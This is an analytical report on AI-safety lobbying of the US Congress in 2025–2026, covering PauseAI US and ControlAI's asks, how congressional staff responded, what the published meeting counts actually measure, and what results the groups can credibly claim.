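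None of these figures measures support for a treaty with China. The 97 per cent figure is the least useful, because someone who only wanted a warning label on chatbots would have said yes. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so a sceptical staffer might discount its poll. The 80 per cent figure is probably the best one for a volunteer to use, since the Special Competitive Studies Project aims to help America compete with China and had no reason to want a pause. Statements by famous people are also weak evidence of support for a treaty, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in Torres's handout and then carried on building more powerful systems.

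A poll also can't show whether people will vote based on an issue, and politicians care about that more. A volunteer who has flown in from Alaska to talk about superintelligence is some evidence that at least one constituent will.

### "Treaty" or "multilateral agreement"

Connor Leahy's advice to say "multilateral agreement" makes more sense given that a treaty needs 67 votes if all senators vote, and no AI bill had come close to that kind of support. Presidents make most American international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. The broader phrase covers those agreements too and avoids a long discussion with a staffer about Senate votes.

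The drawback is that a later president can easily abandon an agreement of this kind. A treaty isn't much safer, though, as the American withdrawal from the 1987 missile treaty showed. The MIRI employee who preferred "treaty" for constituents is probably right about a first meeting, where the staffer has to remember what the visitor wanted. Someone who returns to a Senate office to discuss how a deal might work should be ready for Leahy's version. Both words imply that other countries would have to stop too, which is the point volunteers most need to get across.

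### How much to ask for

ControlAI also leads with a large request, but its ban would cover only superintelligence. The ban would apply to American companies, China and non-state groups. PauseAI US's halt would start sooner, because companies would have to stop developing models more powerful than today's. A ban on superintelligence could let companies keep developing more powerful models until they got close to it, and someone would have to decide when they were too close.

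The AI Risk Evaluation Act may or may not meet ControlAI's criterion of addressing extinction risk, because it would give the government a lot of information about the danger but stop almost no one.

PauseAI US sums up its approach as "We lead with a big ask: Pause AI." It argues that legislators and the public can understand waiting until we know what we are doing, whereas talk of technical solutions is confusing and gives outsiders nothing to do. Asking for a pause is also more honest, because most of these volunteers believe that testing alone won't save anyone. It may also make the Act look modest by comparison, which might reassure a senator.

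The drawback of asking for a worldwide halt is that even a convinced legislative assistant can't do much about it. A professional advocate who had tried raising a ban or pause with staffers described blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. A volunteer who presents both requests also sounds inconsistent, because seven years of tests with no pass mark is a strange thing to ask for if AI may soon kill everyone. An office that sees the tests as a reasonable response may decide that it needn't think about the treaty.

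The treaty and a public statement were the better requests for most House offices, because there was no House bill to sign on to. A senator on the commerce committee could help advance the Act, so a volunteer with half an hour there would probably have done better to start with the Act and then explain why it wouldn't be enough without the treaty.

Both requests changed in the autumn. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Encode AI, Humans in Control and Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent evaluations, binding safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to go further. They called this the minimum, though it was more than the Act would do.

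Legislators also took up the large request. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, with Representative Greg Casar sponsoring it in the House, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Volunteers could ask both senators and House members to cosponsor it. But it would be an American law, and as Sanders described it, the pause would not depend on China doing the same. Volunteers who asked an office to sign it would have to explain why America should stop first, although they had learned at PauseCon to say that nobody wanted that.

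## How did congressional staff respond?

Visitors report that congressional staff were nearly always polite, often asked sensible questions and were sometimes already worried about AI. The only story of open contempt came from a paid advocate. No staffer or member of Congress seems to have described one of the visits in public, so all the reports come from people who wanted the meetings to go well. Volunteers have described reactions from about half a dozen offices. The other reports come from professionals, who had more practice and often met staff who covered technology.

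### Polite answers

PauseAI's lobbying guide warns volunteers that if they ask a staffer for a cosponsorship, the staffer will probably just promise to get back to them. The MIRI employee who wrote about PauseCon met staff at four offices and reports no commitments from them. He thought his group had made progress, but he found staffers hard to read and noted that their job is to be friendly and make people feel heard.

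A visitor can learn almost nothing from a reply like this. Staffers can't commit the member, so one who plans to recommend the bill would give the same answer as one who soon forgets it. The response to a follow-up email might show the difference, but the MIRI employee published his account the week after PauseCon, too soon to know.

Orpheus, who met congressional staffers on behalf of the Center for AI Safety in 2023, had the same difficulty over many more meetings. In a conversation with hath, he recalls how grateful staffers were to meet someone who would answer basic questions, but warns that they are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time.

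A commenter on Orpheus and hath's conversation was harsher, writing that offices hire many staffers for their "skill at pretending that they're listening". The commenter had tried AI policy work in Washington starting in 2018 and admits it went badly, which may explain some of the bitterness. But they agreed with Orpheus that the relationships he built were worth more than any promise to think about AI.

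### Questions from staff

At PauseCon, one staffer asked the MIRI employee about his timelines, meaning how soon he expected very powerful AI. He answered with AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. "Timelines" is jargon among people who worry about AI, so if the staffer used the word, they had probably talked to such people or read their work. But the MIRI employee may have been paraphrasing an ordinary question about when all this was supposed to happen.

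Another staffer asked about PauseAI's contact with AI companies. PauseAI's official answer is that it has none, but that would have ended the discussion quickly, so the MIRI employee answered from his own conversations. The staffer may have wanted to know whether the visitors were independent of the industry, or whether they knew what they were talking about. The official answer suggests that they are independent but makes them seem less informed.

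The questions Orpheus heard in 2023 were more basic. Staffers asked him what a large language model was and how many companies were building frontier AI. Some asked about deepfakes, and others asked how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. The PauseCon questions sound better informed, as one would expect after three more years of AI news. But two questions are too few to show a trend, and Orpheus had offered to explain the basics, which may have prompted simpler questions.

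Staffers who asked questions were paying attention, at least for a moment, but questions are also an easy way to fill half an hour with a stranger. The requests for draft legislation that Orpheus kept getting look more serious, because an office that plans to do nothing has little use for the text of a bill. But the same commenter gave a less flattering explanation. In this account, staffers get annoyed when visitors bring them a new problem and expect them to solve it, so they ask for a draft as a polite way to hand the work back.

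### Staffers who were already worried

The worried staffer Blair met through his Pittsburgh coalition told him that when he warned the member, the member kept replying that he needed to see that extinction risk was a top priority for his constituents. Blair was delighted, because his coalition exists to show this.

It may be the most useful response on record, because the member named something that would change his mind. It is also an easy condition for a politician to set, since few districts are likely to rank extinction above prices or health care, and a coalition of a few local organisations can't show that Pittsburgh does. The member may have been sincere, or he may have been politely refusing his own employee. Blair heard the response second-hand and couldn't tell which.

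Orpheus had also expected more scepticism than he met. Some staffers told him they could see how AI might threaten global security, and a few said, unprompted, that they worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Most of them had no plans to work on the problem. They were glad that someone else was thinking about it and didn't expect their member to. Volunteers will probably meet this reaction often and could easily mistake it for support.

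De Simone, PauseAI US's paid organiser, had a different experience in late 2024. He found that staff in many offices had never heard that people might lose control of AI, and that he was often the first to bring it up. This is hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's claim that the Center for AI Policy was meeting most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. The Center may have talked mainly about other dangers, or the staffers may have changed jobs or forgotten. The commenter on Orpheus's account had heard staffers described as having "goldfish memory", because so many people compete for their attention. If that is right, one visit in April would do little good by the autumn unless the volunteer kept in touch.

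### Contempt, and the objections volunteers prepared for

Only one hostile staffer is on record, in a story that Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told volunteers during the PauseCon training. He said that a famously rude staffer had asked him whether his group were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that stopping alone would obviously be stupid and that America should negotiate as it did in the Cold War, to which the staffer reportedly said "huh".

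This is Leahy's own retelling, made public by the MIRI employee, who was in the audience. Leahy didn't name the staffer or the office in the surviving version. He was using the story to teach people how to answer a hostile question, so he had a reason to make the ending neat. Even if it happened exactly as he said, "huh" isn't agreement. The question is believable, since staffers had asked Orpheus a politer version of it.

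Volunteers don't seem to have published any reports of hostile congressional staff. The closest case is the professional advocate who got blank stares when talking about a ban or pause. Staff who disagree don't need to be rude, since they can let the half-hour meeting run out.

Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* gives visitors a scripted answer to each of 11 objections. Some of the objections come from Britain, where Leticia García Martínez briefs politicians for ControlAI. Torres passes on lessons from García Martínez, whose *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes three objections that appear almost unchanged on the sheet. The table shows the six objections that can be compared with reports of real meetings.

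| Objection | Torres's answer | Reports of it from meetings |
|---|---|---|
| It sounds like science fiction | The people building AI are the ones warning about it | Orpheus expected it in 2023 and was surprised by how open-minded staffers were |
| Regulation stifles innovation | Rules would cover only the most powerful systems, and safety standards made people willing to fly | Staffers in Washington in 2023, as a question |
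| China won't cooperate | Everyone loses if any country builds superintelligence it can't control | Staffers in 2023 and the rude staffer in Leahy's story, as a fear of losing to China |
| Company bosses are hyping AI | The scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people, and employees gave up millions of dollars to speak out | British politicians, sometimes |
| Governments couldn't even regulate social media | This is why rules should come before a product's release | Some British politicians |
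| A company's board would stop anything dangerous | Boards don't always prevent harm | One British politician |

The other five objections are that experts disagree, that there are more immediate problems, that programmers can simply make AI safe, that AI is just a tool, and that nobody can stop progress. They are plausible enough, but none of the visitors describes an American staffer raising them.

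Torres supports his answer about boards with a poor example. He says that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and lost within days. The board did remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned in less than a week, but the board's stated reason was that he had not been candid with it. A staffer who remembered this could dismiss the answer. The volunteer would also have raised the subject to rebut an argument that American offices may never make.

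### Introductions to other offices

An introduction to another office is better evidence than a compliment, because a staffer who refers a crank to a colleague will be blamed for it. But the New Jersey volunteers at PauseCon got only a potential lead on two or more offices. The MIRI employee heard about it from them and wrote too early to say whether any of those offices agreed to a meeting.

Orpheus got introductions, and some offices sent him work they were drafting. He says the clearest signs of interest came from a minority of his meetings. When hath asked whether region or politics predicted who would be sympathetic, Orpheus said not really, though he had only about four strong allies to go by.

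Blair's second meeting, after the Hugging Face attack, was with a legislative assistant who he says has been very appreciative of his updates and wants to stay in touch. The office chose to hear the news explained by Blair, though any office might have wanted an explanation at that point.

### No answer

Not every request led to a meeting. De Simone couldn't book every office for PauseCon, and Blair was still waiting to hear from one local office when he wrote about his coalition. Blair thinks offices that don't answer are usually busy rather than avoiding the visitor, and recommends politely trying again.

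García Martínez takes the same view of British politicians. She followed up relentlessly, and nobody got angry with her. Some thanked her. She and Blair are probably right that giving up after one email is a mistake, but they can only know why an office was slow to answer if it eventually replied. An office that has decided not to meet a group about human extinction would also stay silent, and volunteers have not published how many requests went unanswered.

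### Why good meetings are weak evidence

Most people who wrote about their meetings were trying to persuade others to lobby too. Blair's post appealed for more local coalitions, and the MIRI employee ended his by inviting readers to join in. At least 60 volunteers had meetings arranged for them at PauseCon, but his is the only detailed account that is easy to find. A volunteer who had been bored, embarrassed or ignored would have had much less reason to write 2,000 words about it.

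Less happy reports tend to appear in the comments under other people's posts. The Californian who felt that a phone call to Buffy Wicks's office had gone badly said so in a comment on an appeal for more calls. A British reader complained under García Martínez's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) of getting automated replies from their member of Parliament, or sympathetic ones that carefully promised nothing. Neither person had held a meeting, so their comments don't show what bad meetings are like, but they suggest that accounts of bad meetings might also be found in comments.

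Even the favourable accounts can be vague. A PauseAI volunteer who claims to be very bad at lobbying reports having had "some positive impact" on a representative's office, which could mean anything from a cosponsorship to a friendlier phone call.

To their credit, Orpheus and the MIRI employee both warned readers that staffers are courteous to everyone, and Blair says that his early success rests on one case. But someone who knows that staffers are paid to be nice still has to guess how much of the courtesy was sincere.

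García Martínez deals with this by ignoring compliments and looking for actions, such as an introduction, an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament, or public support for her campaign. By May 2025, a third of the British lawmakers she had met and asked for public support had given it. Torres's sheet repeats the figure without saying that it comes from Britain, so a volunteer could easily conclude that a third of American legislators sign up after one meeting. García Martínez also asked lawmakers in person, whereas volunteers in Washington mostly meet staffers.

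Her experience also shows that discouraging reactions can mislead. When she first showed her campaign statement to staffers and members of Parliament, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026. She now asks how many people feedback comes from before acting on it. By that standard, volunteers in Congress have little to go on. The blank stares one advocate got when talking about a pause are weak evidence, and so is the fact that two staffers came to meet the MIRI employee in Donald Norcross's office.

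### What members of Congress have said themselves

Legislators have talked publicly about their fears of AI, though without crediting volunteers. On 16 April 2026, two days after the last PauseCon meetings, members of a House subcommittee discussed their fears at a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that the discussion turned existential, but several of the worries were much narrower. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about a ban on using people's likenesses in AI pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system's moral views could stop American forces from using lethal force, which is almost the opposite of what most PauseCon volunteers feared.

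Alarm about catastrophe was much more common by September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that is holding the AI Risk Evaluation Act, called the prospect "scary stuff" on a television talk show. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* linked the sudden concern to a departing Anthropic researcher's warning, which had gone viral that week. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the paper that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before.

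Silverman's claim was an exaggeration, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. But if it was even half right, it is unclear what three years of meetings with staff had achieved. Many staffers had heard the argument by then, some from people who worked in the field, but they may never have passed it on to their bosses. Or their bosses may have heard it and been unmoved until a viral resignation put it in the news. Volunteers would prefer a third explanation, that the meetings had prepared some offices to take the warning seriously.

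Staffers could say which of these is closest to the truth, whether they wrote a memo after a volunteer's visit, whether they noticed any difference between a constituent and a professional advocate, and whether they remembered the meeting a month later. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't request an office's notes or meeting logs. Until a staffer chooses to talk, nobody outside the offices can tell whether a pleasant meeting changed the staffer's mind.

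## How many offices were reached, and what do the counts measure?

Nobody has published the number of congressional offices that volunteers reached. PauseAI US reports 194 "meetings with lawmakers", the largest total that includes volunteers, but doesn't say how many offices these covered, how many took place in state capitals or how many its paid staff held. The best figure for separate offices is ControlAI's "90+", which counts briefings by its paid staff. Only the congressional offices of Rob Menendez, Andy Kim and Donald Norcross seem to be publicly named as having met volunteers, all in one participant's account of PauseCon.

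### The published figures

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote in March that the group had briefed "279 lawmakers and 90+ US congressional offices". The 279 were apparently members of the British, Canadian and German parliaments, so only the second number concerns Congress.

The oldest figure for the Center for AI Policy comes from *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, an interview with Jason Green-Lowe and his colleague Jakub Kraus, who had met more than 50 staffers by then. They were still drafting the Center's model bill, so the interview took place before April 2024.

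| Date | Source | Figure | Unit | Who went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2023 | Orpheus | About 50 to 70 | Meetings with staffers | One employee of the Center for AI Safety |
| Before April 2024 | *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* | 50+ | Staffers | Center for AI Policy |
| September 2024 | PauseAI US funding proposal | "Dozens" | Politicians, in the US and abroad | Volunteers, including the project's leaders |
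| Late 2024 | De Simone | 16 | Congressional offices | PauseAI US's paid organiser |
| June 2023 to spring 2025 | Green-Lowe | 406 | Congressional meetings | Center for AI Policy, nearly all paid staff |
| By mid-2025 | *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* | Over 150 | Staffers at eight panel briefings | Center for AI Policy, paid staff |
| August 2025 | Billen, of Encode | 20 | Students visiting Sacramento | Students and at least one employee |
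| About September 2025 | *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* | Over 100 | Meetings with federal and state policymakers | PauseAI US, staff and volunteers not separated |
| March 2026 | Miotti | 90+ | Congressional offices | ControlAI, paid staff |
| April 2026 | *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* | At least 60 | Volunteers with meetings arranged | Volunteers |
| April 2026 | *Meeting Cheat Sheet* | 140+ | "Congressional briefings" (actually British) | ControlAI, paid staff |
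| May and October 2026 | PauseAI US | 194 | "Meetings with lawmakers" | Staff and volunteers not separated |
| June 2026 | ControlAI | Over 100 | Members of Congress and staff, or briefings | ControlAI, paid staff |
| Undated | Torchbearer Community | "Dozens" | Meetings with politicians in several countries | Volunteers |

The totals for Orpheus, the Center for AI Policy, PauseAI US and ControlAI add up to roughly 750 meetings, well over one for each of the 535 voting members of Congress, but they don't show that every office was reached. All four groups looked for staffers who covered AI, and De Simone and the Center both concentrated on the committees that deal with it, so they probably often met the same people. If ControlAI counted correctly, at least 90 offices, or about a sixth of Congress, have had a briefing. The published figures don't support a higher minimum.

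### How many offices are 194 meetings?

PauseAI US would have reached 36 per cent of the 535 offices in Congress if all 194 of its meetings had been held there, each with a different office. It almost certainly reached fewer. The earlier total of over 100 covered policymakers "at both the federal and state level", according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. If the 194 includes that earlier total, some of the meetings were with state legislators or their staff.

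Repeat meetings, which PauseAI's lobbying guide recommends, would further lower the number of separate offices behind a meeting count. Blair's *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* advises visiting a senator's local office and then calling the Washington staffer. A volunteer who did both would have two meetings with one office in a week or two.

Nobody outside PauseAI US knows how many of its 194 meetings were with state offices or how many were repeat meetings with the same office. Under the modest assumptions that a quarter were with state offices and that each congressional office had two meetings, the group would have reached about 73 congressional offices, or 14 per cent of Congress.

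"Lawmakers" is probably a loose term too, since volunteers mostly meet staffers. A small group could plausibly have held 194 conversations if most were with legislative assistants, but that many with senators and representatives would be remarkable.

Copies of the group's donation page from May and October 2026 give the same number. It is much more likely that nobody updated the page than that PauseAI US and its 50-odd local groups held no meetings for five months, so the true total was probably higher by October.

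The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings are even harder to convert into a number of offices. Its staff would have reached 406 offices, three-quarters of Congress, if they never met with the same one twice, but only about 51 if they met with the same offices every quarter. Green-Lowe describes regular meetings, which suggests the number was in the lower half of that range. He also mentions committee counsels, lawyers who work for a committee, so some meetings weren't with a member's own office.

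### Sixty volunteers with three offices each

A lobby day makes the problem worse, because several constituents share the same senators. Suppose 60 volunteers come to Washington, three from each of 20 states and each from a different House district, and each visits their representative and both senators. That makes 180 pairs of a volunteer and an office. But the three volunteers from each state have the same two senators, so the pairs cover at most 100 offices, 60 in the House and 40 in the Senate.

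The number of meetings depends on how the volunteers organise themselves. Suppose three volunteers come from each of 20 states, all from different House districts, and each visits the offices of their representative and both senators. If the three from each state visit their senators together, the lobby day produces 100 meetings. If they go separately, it produces 180 meetings with the same 100 offices, and each senator's staff hears the same request three times. Going separately gives a higher total, but going together might do more to persuade a senator's staff.

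The number of offices can't exceed the number of districts represented plus twice the number of states, which gives a ceiling of 96 offices for PauseCon.

PauseAI US had held over 100 meetings by about September 2025, so it added fewer than 94 to reach its total of 194 by the following May. If that total includes PauseCon, the group can't have counted every volunteer at every office, because 60 volunteers with full schedules would have added 180. It may have counted each appointment once, which would be the sensible method. Or it may have last updated the figure before April, in which case the total leaves out PauseCon, its largest lobbying event.

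### Offices, people and briefings

ControlAI's US counts changed units between March and June 2026. In March, Miotti counted more than 90 offices. In June, the group claimed on its US work page to have briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff, and further down the page it gave the figure as "100+ briefings". These could be three quite different totals, since one briefing might include three people from the same office, and one staffer might be briefed twice. If they all measure the same thing, ControlAI added only about ten in three months, which would be slow for a group that had just announced plans to expand significantly in the United States. More likely, someone rounded a number and was careless about what it counted.

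Totals also vary widely with the unit counted, even in careful research. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, counts 3,410 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023. A lobbyist with two clients appears twice in that total, which is 60 per cent higher than the number of individual people, 2,136. Both figures are correct, and Public Citizen, unlike the AI safety groups, published both.

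Miotti reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five messages each. An American who writes to one representative and two senators sends three messages, so a large number of messages can come from a fairly small number of voters.

By June the group's US page gave a count of over 195,000 messages. If this continues the earlier count, it includes some from Britain, though probably not many. An outside review, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the number of emails from the group's British subscribers at a little over 10,000.

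### The 140 "congressional briefings"

Alon Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for visitors recommends an article containing "Lessons from 140+ congressional briefings on AI safety", but the briefings were for British parliamentarians and their staff, not Congress. The article, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefings she gave, of which 42 per cent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent with members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The version she published in May 2025 was also about Britain, and described meetings with over 70 parliamentarians and eight separate meetings with staffers.

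Torres gets the article's title nearly right, so he probably read "lawmakers" and assumed they were American. The mistake matters because a volunteer could repeat it to a congressional staffer, who might well ask which offices took part. It also makes the advice look more relevant than it is. García Martínez met the parliamentarian in person in 126 of her 140 first briefings, and only staff in the other 14. A volunteer in Washington can expect to meet only staff in the large majority of first briefings.

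Her count is still the best of these. She gives the period, September 2024 to February 2026, and says that two ControlAI employees attended most of the briefings. She also separates first briefings from follow-ups, which bring the total to over 150, so 140 is close to the number of different people or offices she reached. PauseAI US could publish the same breakdown for its 194 meetings and add whether a volunteer or an employee led each one.

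### What could check the numbers

Federal lobbying disclosures can't be used to check the counts because they don't record individual meetings. *Lobbying Report* (2026), a filing for the first three months of the year, covers an organisation with an address in Dover, Delaware, that lobbies about "uncontrolled superintelligence" and other subjects. Jeffrey Starr, who signed it, listed six lobbyists, including the former congressman Chris Stewart and former aides to members of both parties. He also listed the bills they worked on, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act. But he only had to list the House and the Senate as contacts, so the entry would have been the same for one phone call to each chamber as for 300 meetings.

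The disclosures would also leave out volunteers, since the law applies only to people paid to lobby. It doesn't count a paid employee as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for the organisation. PauseAI US's tax returns should show what it spends on lobbying, but not its volunteers' unpaid hours.

Office calendars would be much better evidence because they would give a date, a staffer's name and perhaps the visitors' names, but the public can't demand them. A few members publish their own schedules. These show the member's meetings rather than a legislative assistant's, so they would leave out nearly every meeting that volunteers have described. Even a complete calendar would leave out volunteers who dropped in without an appointment, and it might include appointments that the member didn't keep.

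The groups could publish lists of their meetings. PauseAI US could do this most easily for PauseCon, because De Simone booked the appointments and must have had a schedule. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices that accepted his edits, but a meeting is less sensitive than an edit to a bill. Offices that would rather not appear beside a group that talks about extinction could stay anonymous. A list giving only each meeting's state, chamber, party and date, whether it was a first meeting, and whether a volunteer led it would answer most of the questions about the 194. Outsiders would still have to trust the group unless the list included names, which would let a journalist phone a few offices to check.

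No list would include meetings that volunteers arranged locally and never reported. PauseAI US already has this problem with phone calls. It has tried to raise $10,000 for two years of Muster, software that would log calls automatically, and had $6,375 from nine supporters when its donation page was last copied. The appeal is about calls, so visits to district offices could still go unrecorded.

Legislators' press releases are independent of the groups, but they record very few contacts. Rep. Ted Lieu's July 2026 release, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, lists ControlAI among the supporters of a bill that would let regulators slow down or shut off a dangerous AI system. That is good evidence that the group and the bill's sponsors had been in touch, which no count of briefings can provide. But an organisation can endorse a bill by email, so the release doesn't show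 that anyone met. Press releases also leave out offices that took a meeting and then did nothing, which are probably the great majority.

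## What results did the groups claim, and does the record support them?

PauseAI US claims one specific political result, that it helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Senators rejected such a plan in July 2025, but a Tennessee senator, state officials and much larger campaigns probably had far more to do with it than the 500 calls the group reported. The volunteers' requests at PauseCon had no visible effect on the AI Risk Evaluation Act by late June 2026, when it still had the same two cosponsors as in March. Congress became much more alarmed about AI that autumn, but lawmakers mostly cited rogue AI agents and warnings from inside the industry.

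### What the groups say they achieved

On its fundraising pages, PauseAI US makes four claims that bear on results:

- Phone calls. It has inspired over a thousand calls to representatives, "with 500 going toward successfully preventing AI regulation preemption".
- Contact with lawmakers. It has held 194 meetings and driven over 5,000 calls and emails.
- Local groups. It has founded more than 50 across 25 states.
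- Public debate. It expects "most of our positive impact" to come from moving the Overton window, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass.

The meetings, emails and local groups measure effort. The group doesn't claim to have gotten any law passed. It says strong regulation short of a pause would still make "a better world". That position is reasonable for a campaign, but it lets the group count almost any AI law as a partial success, whoever got it passed.

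Professionals make the more specific claims. Jason Green-Lowe says three offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Blair, the Pittsburgh oboist, says his coalition has produced no law or public statement.

### The 500 calls and the 2025 moratorium

The preemption claim is ambiguous. It could mean only that 500 people phoned in support of a campaign that won, but a donor reading quickly could easily take it to mean that the calls won the campaign. The appeal is undated and doesn't specify which preemption fight it refers to, though the best known is the one over the 2025 AI moratorium.

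In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a provision barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The provision applied to AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, so it would have covered much more than frontier AI, including software that screens job applicants. Senators can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. Republican senators therefore made the ban a condition on funding. A state that enforced its own rules would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

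At the end of June, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reached a deal with Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. She then backed out, and by the end of 30 June she was a lead sponsor of an amendment deleting the provision, alongside Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican. Senators adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4.30 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

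The compromise still looked viable a day before the vote. Once Blackburn withdrew from it, the ban's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 votes are therefore a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Any group claiming credit would need to show how it influenced a handful of Republicans, especially Blackburn.

Blackburn said that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children online and for privacy. Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices also mattered to her as a senator from the home of country music. The Markup (2025) reports that the dissenting Republicans objected to deepfakes, lost jobs and the infringement of states' rights. None of these reasons concerns the risk of extinction, though PauseAI US's callers may have raised them too.

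### Who else fought the moratorium

Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among the provision's opponents, and also mentioned conservative governors, faith leaders and child-safety experts. *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a similar list. State officials had an obvious interest in keeping their powers. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator argued that the ban probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

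Other groups also mobilised far more of the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen collected over 25,000 petition signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. The total later passed 60,000, if Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes the same campaign. Issue One, a political reform nonprofit, says that it took former members of Congress to meetings on Capitol Hill and mobilised more than 60,000 "grassroots advocates", who may well be the same people who signed the petition.

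The 500 calls equal less than 1 per cent of the petition's 60,000 signatures. A call takes more effort than a signature, and PauseAI US says it counts only the calls that people reported. If only one caller in four filled in the form, there were 2,000 calls, still far fewer than the signatures.

PauseAI US doesn't say where its callers lived or whom they phoned, which matters more than how many calls they made. Online appeals at the time told Americans to phone their own senators every day, and also the offices of John Thune, Chuck Schumer and Lindsey Graham. If 500 calls were spread evenly over the Senate, each office would get five. Blackburn's office might have noticed fifty calls from Tennessee in the last week of June.

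The record supports only the weakest form of the claim, that the group's supporters took part in a campaign that succeeded. No public evidence suggests that the vote would have gone differently without them. Much bigger members of the coalition couldn't prove that their own work changed the result either, although Public Citizen called the vote a major victory for the American people and Issue One said that it had worked tirelessly.

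### Later attempts at preemption

The phrase "successfully preventing" has also become less accurate. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and dropped it after renewed opposition. PauseAI US's 500 calls may have been part of that fight instead. If so, the same doubts apply, because most of the same groups opposed it. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

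Blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws came up again in September 2026, when senators including Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered it for certain risks from AI models while negotiating an AI safety bill. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, cites a lobbyist and a Senate aide for this. If those are catastrophic risks, the draft could override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two laws that AI safety groups worked hardest for.

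PauseAI US's supporters would find this version harder to oppose than the 2025 moratorium, which offered them nothing. The new draft would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products and let the government ask a court to block the release of a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers alongside preemption. A volunteer who had phoned against preemption in 2025 and asked for federal tests in April 2026 would have had to decide which mattered more, but the talks had stalled by the end of September.

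### Cosponsors of the AI Risk Evaluation Act

Cosponsorship is the clearest test of whether PauseCon's lobbying worked. Blackburn cosponsored the Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote, in mid-March 2026. That was about four weeks before PauseCon, so volunteers at the event cannot have persuaded her.

On 22 June 2026, ten weeks after the last PauseCon meetings, LegisLetter still listed two cosponsors for the bill, Blumenthal and Blackburn. Up to 36 senators had constituents at PauseCon, but no senator had cosponsored the bill since it ended. Neither New Jersey senator, Andy Kim or Cory Booker, was on the list, and only one of the 28 members of the committee holding the bill had cosponsored it.

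Ten weeks is a short time, since a staffer has to find time to brief the senator before anyone signs anything, and Blackburn took more than five months to join. PauseAI US also told its volunteers to lead with the treaty and treat the Act as a compromise, so some may have barely mentioned the Act. Still, ten weeks was enough time for a second meeting and both of the follow-up emails that PauseAI's guide recommends.

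A senator who joined after June would be harder to credit to PauseCon, because the Hugging Face attack in July gave every senator another reason to sign. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September, writing that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, Solender reports.

### The five offices since April

Of the five legislators whose offices the MIRI employee visited, Kim has done the most since April. Volunteers met with one of his staffers that month. A few months later, he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with fellow Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

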